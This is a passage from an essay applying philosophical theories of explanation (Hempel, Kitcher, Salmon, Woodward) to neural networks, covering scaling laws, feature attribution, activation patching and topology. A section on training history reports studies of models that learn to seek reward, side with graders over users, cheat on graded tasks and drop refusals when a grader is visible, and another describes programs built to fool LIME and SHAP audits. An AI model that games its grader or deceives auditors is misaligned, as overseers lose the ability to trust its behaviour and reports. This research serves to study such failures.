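Suppose these rates hold beyond the test, and the model gets a sum with many carries right. The requirement rules out explaining this success by the model's overall reliability of 90%, because we know that the sum needed many carries, and the rate for such sums is 30%. The 30% rate can't explain the success either, because on Hempel's model an explanation must make the outcome likely. The success therefore has no I-S explanation unless someone finds a further feature of the sum that made success likely. If the model gets one of the other sums right, the 97% rate does explain it.

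Many ways of narrowing the class don't change the probability. Half of a sample of radon decays in 3.82 days whatever the temperature or pressure, so an explanation of how much is left after a week can leave both out. Hempel also exempted probabilities that follow from the mathematics of probability alone, because they explain nothing. An example is the model's 100% success rate on the sums with many carries that it answered correctly.

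Which explanation is acceptable depends on what the explainer knows. Hempel called this epistemic relativity and concluded that an I-S explanation, unlike a D-N explanation, cannot be true regardless of what anyone knows. An engineer who can run the network on this sum can use a much narrower reference class than an outsider with test results. If the program always picks the highest-scoring word, the probability in the engineer's class is 0 or 1, and the engineer can replace the statistical argument with a deduction. If the program draws a word at random, the network's last layer gives the probability, but a log of the draw would again allow a deduction. Statistical explanations of a chatbot's outputs are therefore mostly needed because information is missing, whereas for radioactive decay, according to standard physics, there is no further information to find.

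### Does reliability explain a prediction?

Erasmus and colleagues use I-S explanation to explain the mammogram classifier's accuracy. They treat details of the training process as the statistical laws and facts about the training images as the particular facts. Together, these explain the accuracy if they make the network's outputs likely to be accurate.

Páez objects that this changes what is being explained, since Hempel designed the I-S model for individual events. For a single prediction, the only law available seems to be that the network is reliable. Suppose a program labels a picture of a cat "cat", and someone explains this by saying that the program labels nearly all cat pictures correctly. Páez replies that we knew this already, because nobody would have deployed the program otherwise, and that it doesn't explain how the program reached this label. He also considers laws that link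 features of the image to the label. But an image classifier learns its own features, so someone would have to discover them, and the features that a method such as LIME highlights in one picture may not matter in the next.

Páez is right about the single prediction if the question is how the network reached it. But Hempel's model requires so little of an explanation that the reliability law counts as explaining why the label was to be expected, provided that nothing we know about the picture puts it in a class that the network labels less reliably.

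Páez's complaint about the explanandum is too strict, because Hempel also explained frequencies. If we cross pea plants that each have one pure red-flowered and one pure white-flowered parent, the laws of genetics make it highly probable that about 75% of a large sample of offspring will have red flowers. A classifier's accuracy is the same kind of frequency, but Erasmus and colleagues do not cite a law that would explain it. "The developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms" is a particular fact. A suitable law would be that networks of this design, trained in this way on about that many images, very probably agree with radiologists at about the observed rate. Researchers could test such a law by training many networks.

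The I-S model is also a problem for Erasmus and colleagues' thesis that added complexity never makes a phenomenon less explainable. They accept that new facts can lower the probability of the explanandum, but say that the explanation is then less successful, though still an explanation. In the test of 1,000 sums, adding the fact that a sum needs many carries cuts the support for success from 0.9 to 0.3. On Hempel's model, the argument without this fact is then unacceptable, and the argument with it doesn't explain the success. Erasmus and colleagues come close to this view when they say that a mutation in the gene BRCA1, which makes breast cancer more likely, could not explain a patient's cancer if the probability were lower.

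### Many facts from few patterns

In the philosopher Philip Kitcher's unificationist account, science explains by deriving many phenomena from the same few patterns of argument, which reduces the number of types of fact that we have to accept without explanation.

Kitcher's account, as Prasetya describes it, starts from schematic sentences, in which letters replace some of the words, such as "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". Filling instructions specify what may replace each letter; here, A must be replaced by the name of an allele, a variant of a gene. An argument pattern consists of a series of schematic sentences, their filling instructions, and a note of which sentences are premises and which follow from others. A set of patterns unifies our beliefs better if it yields more kinds of conclusion, uses fewer patterns, and has more stringent filling instructions. If stringency were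 not required, the pattern "all F are G, this is F, so this is G" would unify everything. Newton's mechanics meets all three criteria well, because a few laws, filled in with masses, positions and velocities, yield the orbits of planets, the paths of projectiles and the tides.

Unification helps exclude the irrelevant premises that Hempel's deductive model allows. The rule that the loan network refuses every woman with certain financial figures needs a second rule for men, whereas a single rule that doesn't mention sex covers everyone. The unificationist can therefore reject the rule about women.

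Prasetya argues that the mammogram classifier fails Kitcher's test. Its filling instructions are stringent, since only an image's pixel values may go in. But it classifies only breast tissue, so it yields a narrow range of conclusions. And if each weight counts as a schematic premise, it has an enormous number of premises. Prasetya concludes that the network cannot provide a unifying explanation unless someone finds a small set of principles from which the weights follow. The same applies to AI systems in general.

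Replying in *Interpretability and Unification* (2022), Erasmus and Brunet accept that adding a network's details can make a set of patterns less unified. They argue that derivations from a less unified set are still explanations, though they may advance our understanding less. They add that unification is a standard for whole theories. AI research meets it to some degree because it uses the same patterns repeatedly. For example, gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights in training, is part of the analysis of many different systems. The classifier's architecture, ResNet-18, can also sort everyday images into 1,000 categories.

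Their defence of less unified derivations gives up too much, because it removes Kitcher's way of excluding irrelevant ones. He accepted only derivations in the set that best unifies our beliefs. If derivations from less unified sets also count, the rule about women is an explanation again.

The appeal to theories works better and also reveals a weakness in Prasetya's count. Almost every unit follows the same pattern of calculation, and we fill in the weights as we fill in the masses of planets in Newton's theory, so the weights need not be schematic premises. Kitcher wanted few types of unexplained fact, and the millions of weights in a network are all facts of one type. Counted this way, a few patterns cover the loan network, the mammogram classifier and much of a chatbot.

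A derivation that uses these patterns can explain a single output, but it is the same derivation the D-N model provided and is no easier to follow. Unification gives us reason to prefer some derivations to others and to look for regularities that hold across many networks.

### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are the best-known candidates for statistical laws of AI systems. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that larger language models have a lower loss, a measure of how badly they predict the next word. If data and computing power are not the bottleneck, the loss is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of weights, so a model with ten times as many weights has a loss about 16% lower. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results lie close to a straight line.

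This regularity meets many of Hempel's requirements for a law. It covers networks that nobody has trained, and it supports counterfactuals, such as what a model's loss would have been with ten times as many weights. But it holds only for a particular way of training. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers had been using too little text for the size of their models, and that a smaller model trained on more text could do better with the same amount of compute. Anyone who explains a model's loss by its size alone therefore violates the requirement of maximal specificity if they also know how much text it was trained on.

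Scaling laws predict loss, which is an average over a huge number of words. They explain tendencies, such as one generation of models predicting text better than the last. A larger model can have a lower loss and still do worse on a given sentence, so a scaling law cannot explain why a chatbot got a museum's opening hours right.

Researchers have also found regularities in later stages of training. After learning to predict text, most chatbots go through reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) splits the resulting changes in the weights into simple components. The largest component alone recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. In tests on 13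 language models and 10 training algorithms, Cai and colleagues could also extrapolate the final change from a short early stretch of training. This sped up training by up to 2.5 times while keeping more than 96% of the reasoning performance. These results also concern a model's average performance.

### Probable answers

Another candidate law comes closer to explaining single outputs. Language models do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even in tasks where that should make no difference. McCoy and colleagues showed this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding them requires only shifting the letters back, so a correct program does equally well on likely and unlikely sentences. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, correctly decoded 51% of the messages when the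 answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was unlikely.

The errors fit the same pattern. One test message decodes to "That's our way of thanking and what we base our work on". The sentence would be much more likely with "thinking", and models tended to replace such odd words with more common ones. When they relied less on the coded text, they often produced well-known sayings. When GPT-4 attempted a cipher with a shift of two, its answers included sentences about ciphers and decryption, apparently because the instructions contained such words.

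Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. To get the odds of one answer over another, multiply the odds before seeing the evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is under the first answer than under the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reads the coded letters imperfectly, so that they favour "thanking" over "thinking" by only 10 to 1, while "thinking" is 100 times as common in such a sentence. The combined odds are then 10 to 1 for "thinking", a probability of about 91%. If the model decoded perfectly, the letters would rule out "thinking", however common it is.

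We should therefore expect the effect to shrink as models decode better. When McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, accuracy was much higher, though it was still higher for likely sentences than for unlikely ones. Current models can also write and run a short program to undo the cipher, in which case the likelihood of the sentence should hardly affect the answer. "Language models do better on probable answers" is too broad to be a good law, because the effect depends on the model and how it worked out the answer.

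The difference between 51% and 13% shows a tendency, but neither rate is high enough to explain a single success on Hempel's model. The lower rate might explain a single failure, since 87% of the answers to unlikely messages were wrong. The preference for probable text is most useful for explaining a contrast, such as why the language model wrote "thinking" and not "thanking". It shows why an error would take this form, but not that the preference caused this particular error. To establish that, someone would have to change the sentence or the instructions and see whether the output changed.

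### Training history

We can also ask how a model came to have a tendency. RL can make a habit more common even if the grader never looks at it, provided that the habit tends to accompany answers that score well. Suppose a grader rewards only correct answers, and some answers also agree with the user's guess. One round of training multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.5 and of every wrong answer by 0.5:

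| Answer | Before | Multiplier | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees with user | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.45 |
| Correct, disagrees | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| Wrong, agrees with user | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Wrong, disagrees | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

Agreement rises from 0.40 to 0.50, although nothing rewarded it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) gives the general formula. Let s measure the trait in an answer (here 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise), and let ω be the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The new average of s equals the average of ω·s under the old probabilities. Since ω averages 1 under those probabilities, the change in the trait is the average of ω·s minus the product of the averages of ω and s, which is their covariance. In the example it is 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10. The formula has a second term if the value of s for a given answer can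 change during training, as it can when s measures the network's activations. Biologists call this result the Price equation and use it to describe how traits spread under natural selection.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In different runs, the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time. The researchers then gave the trained model 512 questions with wrong hints. If at least half of the training hints had been right, it followed almost every wrong one. The changes they measured closely matched those they estimated from the Price equation.

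This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Price equation follows from the definitions of ω and s, so no experiment could refute it. Calculating ω also requires the model from both before and after the update. The match shows that the sampling was accurate enough. By Hempel's standard, such a theorem cannot explain an empirical fact. The explanation comes from the empirical premises that the training program made correct answers more likely and that correct answers often agreed with the hint.

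Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, examines which pressures in training make a trait spread. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures these pressures, and the team checked it on several models and training methods. The paper predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in every task, such as working out what the grader rewards, because a trick suited to one kind of task earns reward only there. The forum post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. In that model, the rarer reasoning about the grader is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to prevail, and the threshold is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

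Evidence on whether RL makes real models seek reward is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more often with the grader. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), by the forum author vigji, repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it counts against a law that RL always makes models seek reward. The effect may depend on how varied the training is, though neither experiment isolated that factor.

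A model's training history mainly explains its tendencies. The philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that a school's policy of admitting only children who can read explains why everyone in the class can read, but not why any one child can. RL differs from such a policy because it changes the model instead of choosing among finished ones. Even so, the model in the table would have agreed with the user 40% of the time without that round of training, so the training is at best part of why it agreed on a given occasion. If training has made a model behave a certain way almost every time, the history can support an I-S explanation of a single output. For example, a model trained like the one that followed almost every wrong hint will very probably follow the next one. Given the weights, the history adds nothing to this probability, but it still explains why the weights are as they are.

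The features of the history that matter are often hard to identify. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares two experiments in which researchers trained models on bad conduct. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it then behaved badly in unrelated conversations, for example by suggesting that a bored user take random expired medicines. In 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks that encouraged cheating. It cheated on other graded tasks, but it still refused to help ordinary users with a terrorist plot. It dropped such refusals when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. So "Its developers trained it to cheat" explains a harmful answer from this model only if we add that the request looked like a graded task.

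## Explaining by causes

The loan network refuses every woman whose application contains certain figures, but an applicant's sex never helps cause a refusal. To use that fact against a bad explanation, we need an account of causation. Philosophers who discuss neural networks draw mostly on two such accounts. Wesley Salmon traced physical processes from cause to effect, whereas Woodward asks what would have changed if someone had changed the supposed cause from outside.

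### Processes that carry marks

Hempel thought that an explanation shows that an event fits into a pattern of laws. In 1984 Salmon proposed that it shows how the event fits into a network of causal processes and interactions. *Salmon on Explanatory Relevance* (Hitchcock 1995) sets out the definitions. A process is a path through space and time with some continuity in its properties, such as a baseball in flight. It is causal if it can transmit a mark, meaning that a single local interaction changes some property and the change persists without further interactions. If a pitcher scuffs a baseball with sandpaper, the scuff stays on the ball. A spot of light sweeping across a wall can't transmit a mark in this way. A filter in front of one part of the wall dims the spot there, but the spot is as bright as before once it has moved on. Two processes interact causally if they meet and both stay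 changed afterward, like two cars that collide and bend their fenders.

Erasmus and colleagues apply this account to the mammogram classifier. They count inputting the image and each layer's operations as causal processes, and the signals between units as causal interactions. Together these lead to the classification.

Salmon's account handles asymmetry, because only processes that lead up to an event can explain why it occurred. It does worse with irrelevance. Hitchcock imagines a pool player who chalks her cue and sinks the eight ball. The cue gives the cue ball momentum and a spot of blue chalk, and the ball carries both across the table. Both are marks in Salmon's sense, but only the momentum affects where the eight ball ends up. The hexed salt is a problem again if the witch touches it with her wand, because the touch is a real interaction.

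The same difficulty arises in a classifier. Suppose a technician prints a patient's initials in the corner of a mammogram. The initials change some pixels, which change some activations in the first layer, and traces of the change may persist to the last layer. Listing these processes and interactions doesn't establish whether the network would have chosen another class without the initials.

Woodward points out in *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation* that nobody can trace every molecule in a gas, and that physicists explain its behaviour by leaving such details out. Woodward argues in *Explanation* that even a complete record of the molecules' paths would omit the important fact that almost any other starting arrangement with the same temperature, pressure and volume would have led to the same final pressure. Similarly, a record of every activation in a chatbot doesn't show which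 activations could have been different without changing the answer.

### What would have changed

Woodward's own account starts from experiments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An explanation of E needs a true generalisation linking C to E, the actual value of C, and information about how E would differ if C were different. Such information answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions.

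An intervention has to be clean. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, goes through Woodward's four conditions, which are easy to illustrate with the hidden unit h1 of the loan network:

1. The intervention sets the value of h1.
2. While it lasts, h1 no longer depends on income and debt.
3. It affects the score only by way of h1.
4. It does not go along with any other change that affects the score by another route.

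Overwriting the stored value of h1 meets all four conditions for an intervention on h1. Lowering the debt may also raise h1, but it is not an intervention on h1, because debt also affects the score through h2.

This account handles both problems that the D-N model could not solve. Overwriting the stored score would not change the debt, so the score does not explain the debt, though the debt helps explain the score. The applicant's sex explains nothing, because changing it would not change the decision. Likewise, wiping the chalk off the cue ball would not keep the eight ball out of the pocket, so the chalk does not explain why the ball went in.

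The definition is circular in that its conditions already mention causes. Woodward accepts this and doubts that a theory of causation has to define it in non-causal terms to be informative. A theory that conflicts with its rivals about particular cases is at least not empty. The circularity causes few problems in practice. To find out whether h1 affects the score, an engineer needs to know that overwriting h1 doesn't change h2, but doesn't need to know the answer in advance.

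Woodward also doesn't require an explanation to state a law. "My knee hit the desk and tipped over the inkwell" explains the spill because it conveys that the spill depended on the knock. A derivation from laws explains only when it shows such dependence, and some derivations don't. The wider rule about debts of 3 or more is enough to explain the refusal on the D-N model, but not on Woodward's account, because it doesn't specify any figures that would have led to an approval.

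### Intervening on the loan network

To explain the refusal in Woodward's way, we first choose a contrast. Here, the contrast is that the network refused the loan to the applicant with income 3 and debt 4 instead of approving it.

We then choose variables, which could be the two inputs, the two hidden units, or the voltages in the computer's memory. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, objects that Woodward's early formulations give no reason to prefer the higher level. If explanations are better when they answer more what-if questions, the most detailed variables always seem best. Woodward has replied that coarse variables can screen off fine ones. For instance, once we know h1 and h2, knowing which income and debt produced them, or which memory cells hold them, tells us nothing more about the score. This is a good reason to leave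 out the voltages, but it doesn't settle whether to use inputs or hidden units. That depends on whether the person asking can change applications or wants to understand the program.

For an applicant, the inputs are the obvious choice. The next steps are to change one of them at a time, holding the other fixed, and to record the result:

| Change | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | Refuse |
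| Income to 4 | −5 | Refuse |
| Income to 6.5 | 0 | Refuse |
| Income to 7 | 1 | Approve |
| Debt to 3 | −2 | Refuse |
| Debt to 2.6 | 0 | Refuse |
| Debt to 2 | 3 | Approve |

The network would have approved the loan if the debt had been below 2.6 or the income above 6.5. Both the debt and the income are therefore causes of the refusal.

Finally, we state the range over which each dependence holds. Woodward's standard example is Hooke's law, by which a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched. The law holds only up to a point, and stretching the spring too far breaks it. In the loan network, with income fixed at 3, each extra unit of debt lowers the score by 2 when debt is below 2, by 5 between 2 and 3, and by 3 above that. "Each unit of debt lowers the score by 3" is true near the actual application but would mislead someone about to pay off most of the debt.

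The same procedure works for variables earlier in the causal chain, such as training data. Buijsman discusses facial recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin. The systems had been trained mainly on lighter-skinned faces, and the gap shrank considerably when developers added more dark-skinned faces. The result of this intervention explained the gap, which no change to a single photograph could have done.

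### Counterfactual explanations

Many XAI tools automate part of this procedure. A counterfactual explanation shows a rejected applicant a changed application that the model would have approved, usually the one closest to the original. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the method in 2018, and Páez notes that they meant it to help people act as well as understand. In Räz's terms, a counterfactual explanation answers a very narrow contrastive question, because it ignores how the model behaves far from the applicant's figures.

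"You would have got the loan if you had owed less than 2.6" reports a real intervention and its result, so it passes Woodward's test. But it gives only a small part of what he asks for, since it doesn't mention that a higher income would also have worked, or how the score changes in between.

The closest alternative depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the changes to income and debt, the closest approval has a debt just below 2.6, a change of 1.4. If we measure in a straight line, the closest approval changes both, raising income by about 0.5 and lowering debt by about 1.2. If a unit of debt counts three times as much as a unit of income, because it is harder to change, the closest approval has an income just above 6.5. All three answers are correct, and nothing in the network makes one better than the others. Buijsman remarks that realistic distance measures are very difficult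 to construct.

Changing the application also differs from changing the applicant's life. An applicant who takes a second job to raise their income may have to borrow for a car, which raises their debt. Intervening on the input is enough to explain the decision, but good advice also requires knowing how income and debt affect each other in the applicant's life. Nor does the explanation show that debt causes people to default. Páez separates the question of what causes default from the question of what caused the prediction.

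### Feature attribution and its tests

Feature attribution methods give each input feature a number that is meant to measure its importance for an output. LIME generates many slightly altered versions of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the results, counting the versions closest to the original more heavily. SHAP uses a formula that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings. It switches the features one by one from reference values to their actual values, records how much the output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

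LIME and SHAP can differ even on the loan network. If LIME samples only applications within half a unit of the refused one, income never exceeds debt, so h1 stays at 0. LIME then gives income a weight of 0 and debt a weight of −3. For SHAP, we use a reference applicant with income 5, debt 2 and a score of 7. Lowering the income to 3 reduces the score by 4 points if we do it first and by 2 if we do it second. Raising the debt to 4 reduces the score by 10 points if we do it first and by 8 if we do it second. Averaging over the two orders gives −3 for income and −9 for debt, which add up to the whole difference of −12 between the two applicants' scores.

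So income has no importance under one method and accounts for a quarter of the total under the other. Both calculations use interventions, but with different contrasts. LIME compares the applicant with near neighbours, and SHAP compares them with someone who was better off in two ways. If the reference were the approved applicant with income 3 and debt 2, SHAP would give income 0 and debt −8. A number can mislead someone who reads it without its contrast. An applicant who sees −3 for income may conclude that earning slightly more would help, but raising the income to 4 leaves the score at −5.

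In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that this problem is general. They considered methods that are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the reference output, and linear, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. SHAP is complete and linear, and so is integrated gradients, which adds up the effects of tiny changes along a line from the reference to the input. For reasonably rich classes of models, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model responds to changes in a feature. They found that it can work better to decide what one wants to know and then run the model repeatedly on suitable inputs, which is Woodward's procedure without the summary at the end.

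*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often found that methods gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Many had no principled way to choose between them. On Woodward's account, one would first check whether the methods answered the same question.

Some attribution methods fail more badly because their results hardly depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the important pixels of an image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the highlighted images before and after. Plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, changed as they should. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant that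 gives sharper images, barely changed even when the upper layers were random. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, and some methods produced much the same highlighted images as for a properly trained network. The experiment is itself an intervention on the weights, with the explanation as the effect. An explanation that stays the same whatever the weights are can't show how the output depends on them.

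Methods that do run the model can also be deceived. Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built programs that decided every real case by race or gender. LIME and SHAP run a model on altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real person. The programs detected such inputs and decided them by a harmless feature instead. LIME and SHAP then often reported that the harmless feature mattered most. The programs did depend on that feature, but only for inputs unlike real applicants. To catch such a program, an auditor should alter one entry in real applications and keep the result realistic.

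The same check would help with the German credit data, where LIME gave an applicant's status as a foreign worker as the strongest reason for a prediction of bad credit. Someone could change that entry alone and run the random forest again.

### Patching activations

Activation patching intervenes inside the network. An engineer runs the model on one input and stores its activations, then runs it on a second input and overwrites one activation with its value from the first run. If the output changes, the output depended on that activation.

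The refused applicant has h1 = 0 and h2 = 2, and the reference applicant has h1 = 3 and h2 = 0. We can copy one value at a time in either direction:

| Applicant | Patch | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | None | −5 | Refuse |
| Refused | h1 = 3 | 1 | Approve |
| Refused | h2 = 0 | 1 | Approve |
| Reference | None | 7 | Approve |
| Reference | h1 = 0 | 1 | Approve |
| Reference | h2 = 2 | 1 | Approve |

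The first patch supports the explanation that the network refused the loan because h1 was too low, and the second that it refused because h2 was too high. Both explanations pass Woodward's test equally well, and someone who tried only one patch would probably think they had found the cause.

Patching in the other direction shows why changing either value reversed the refusal. Neither value from the refused applicant is enough on its own to turn the reference applicant's approval into a refusal, so the refusal needed both a low h1 and a high h2. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching*, recommend distinguishing the two directions for this reason. It also matters whether we record scores or only decisions. Someone who looked only at the decisions in the last three rows would think that the hidden units did nothing, but each patch moves the score by 6 points,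 half of the 12-point difference between the applicants.

Patching can vary activations independently when no change to the input can. With an income of 3, no amount of debt gives both h1 = 0 and h2 = 0, because any debt low enough to bring h2 to 0 also raises h1. In a large network, however, a patch can create a combination of activations that no input would produce. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that patching selected directions in the activations can change the output by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal use. The intervention then shows that the pathway can affect the output, but not that it did so before the patch.

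Researchers have used a version of patching to look for where language models store facts. Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, gave GPT-2 XL sentences such as one about the city where the Space Needle stands. They added random noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", then restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring those in the middle layers at the last word of the name often brought the answer back. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the strength of a layer's effect in this test barely predicted how well an edit to its weights would work, even though the middle layers had seemed to hold the fact and to be the right place to edit it. On Woodward's account, restoring an activation and rewriting a weight are interventions on different variables,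 so a result for one need not carry over to the other.

These methods need sanity checks too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, takes its title from a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish. Attribution methods, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and comparing it with the same method's results when there is nothing to explain.

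### Whether a network has causes at all

Páez denies that debt and h1 are causes of the refusal, though it has seemed obvious so far that they are. He argues that talk of causes in a network is "purely analogical", because each unit passes on a number, not a physical quantity such as energy. An analogy can help people understand, but it is not a true description, so it can't meet the factivity requirement. His target is Salmon's account, and he grants that Woodward's would suit networks better.

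Buijsman's objection also applies to Woodward's account. Buijsman gives two arguments that machine learning systems are mathematical objects. First, training fits a function to data, and explanations are meant to illuminate that function. Second, a learned model is software, which philosophers have come to regard as an abstract specification of what a computer should do. This is why we can say that a faulty computer has run a program wrongly. Abstract objects don't cause anything, so strictly speaking there are no causes in a network.

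This leaves Buijsman with a problem about direction. Mathematical equations hold both ways, and the methods that find the closest approved application work from a desired output back to an input. One proposal is that dependence runs only from input to output, because many inputs can give the same output. Buijsman rejects it because specifying a distance measure removes the uncertainty about which input to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* makes a similar point about physics: if intervening only means plugging in a number and calculating, we could just as well run the calculation backwards. Buijsman's solution is that a program's instructions have an order, so any computer that runs the network calculates h1 before the score.

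Buijsman acknowledges that this solution relies on causation in the computers that run the program. If so, it seems simpler to explain the output by the running computation. The event to be explained is the refusal of a loan by the bank's computer on a particular day, and a mathematical function can't refuse a loan. Suppose a memory fault flips the sign of the score and the computer approves the loan. The abstract network still assigns −5 to these figures, and only the fault explains the approval.

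Páez anticipates an appeal to hardware and replies that nobody could match the electronic events to the mathematical steps, and that the computer uses different physical parts on each run. But engineers match them whenever they use a debugger, a tool that pauses a program and lets them read or change a stored value. The variable in such an intervention is the number stored for h1, wherever the computer keeps it. Similarly, smoking causes lung cancer, although different smokers may fall ill because of different chemicals in the smoke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, computational explanations count as causal for an interventionist if they correctly describe how outputs vary when someone intervenes on inputs, though some philosophers still classify them as non-causal.

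For most questions about a single output, the two sides would give the same answer with the same numbers. Buijsman's view is more useful where no change to any particular network would help explain the result. Suppose that 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 50 of 100 in another. A network treats the groups alike in that it approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't. It then approves 76 applicants from the first group and 55 from the second. Arithmetic alone rules out equal approval rates here, so looking for a biased weight would not explain the difference. The rates could be equal only if the groups repaid equally often or the network approved applicants who would repay and those who wouldn't at the same rate. Buijsman calls this kind of explanation "explanation by constraint".

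### Explaining by how things connect

In *Topological explanations of deep neural networks*, Rabiza (2026) develops another non-causal approach. A topological property is a fact about how the parts of something connect, or a feature of its shape that survives stretching and bending. Using a schema from the philosopher Daniel Kostić, Rabiza requires a topological explanation to meet four conditions: the system has some topological property, the fact to be explained is empirical, that fact would have been different if the property had been different, and citing the property answers the question someone asked.

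His simplest case comes from the AI researcher Chris Olah. Points on a line belong to two classes. Class A lies between −1/3 and 1/3, and class B lies on both sides of it, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. A network with a single hidden unit can't learn to separate them, however long it is trained. The unit multiplies the input by a weight, adds a constant, and applies a function that always rises. The unit can therefore stretch or squeeze the line, but A stays in the middle, and no single cut-off separates the middle from both ends. With two units the task is easy. One switches on above −1/2 and the other above 1/2, and a point belongs to A if only the first is on.

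This explains the failure better than a list of weights would, because it covers every possible setting of them. As with the deduction of an output, we need to state which cases the explanation covers. Rabiza's generalisation that data with n dimensions need n + 1 hidden units is true only for arrangements like this one, where one class surrounds the other. If all of A lay to the left of B, one unit would be enough. One unit would also be enough for the original data if it computed the distance from zero, which falls and then rises as the input increases.

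It is less clear that the explanation competes with Woodward's. An engineer can intervene by adding a hidden unit and watch the network succeed, but the link between the number of units and success is mathematical. The bridges of Königsberg, a favourite example in this debate, are similar. Euler proved that no walk could cross each of them exactly once. The city could build or demolish a bridge, but mathematics determines whether a given layout allows such a walk.

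Rabiza hopes that topology will help most with networks too large to take apart, but the evidence for this is mixed. Stier and Granitzer generated 10,000 network layouts with between 50 and 500 nodes and trained them to recognise handwritten digits. Layouts did better when the distance from each node to its farthest node, measured along the shortest route, varied more across the network. This is a correlation, and Rabiza supports the causal-sounding conclusion with a general argument that a mix of short and long routes helps networks learn. Corneanu and colleagues used topological features of a network's activations to predict its test accuracy, with errors of 4.6% to 8.45%. Nobody has shown that changing these features would change the accuracy, so they may predict it without causing it.

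Gabrielsson and Carlsson came closer by intervening. They had noticed that the first-layer filters of trained image networks, which respond to edges, tend to form a loop as the edges rotate. Networks with a clearer loop also did better on new data. They then trained otherwise identical networks on one set of digits, with the first layer fixed to an ideal loop, fixed to random filters, or left free to learn. On a different set of digits, the networks with the ideal loop were substantially more accurate than the others. They did not remove the loop from a network that had learned it, so the experiment shows that adding the loop helps but not that trained networks depend on it.

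Methods for explaining neural networks that work on graphs have also moved toward testing changes to the input. GNNExplainer (2019) might pick out a circle of friends as the reason a model predicts that someone will take up basketball, but it estimates the importance of each friendship without deleting any. CF-GNNExplainer (2022) looks for the fewest deletions that reverse the prediction and reruns the model to check. COMBINEX (2025) and XPlore (2026) also test changes to what the graph records about each person, such as whether they already play a ball game.

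## Explaining by mechanisms

Activation patching showed that the loan network's refusal depended on both h1 and h2. If we also know what each unit measures and how the two combine to produce the score, we can see why raising h1 or lowering h2 reversed the refusal, and predict the network's output for applicants it hasn't been tested on. Philosophers call this kind of account a mechanistic explanation.

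### Parts, activities and organisation

In 2000 the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly lead from a starting condition to an end state. One of their examples is the synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. The first cell releases a chemical that drifts across a narrow gap and binds to receptors on the second cell, changing the second cell's voltage. The chemical and the receptors are entities, and releasing, drifting and binding are activities.

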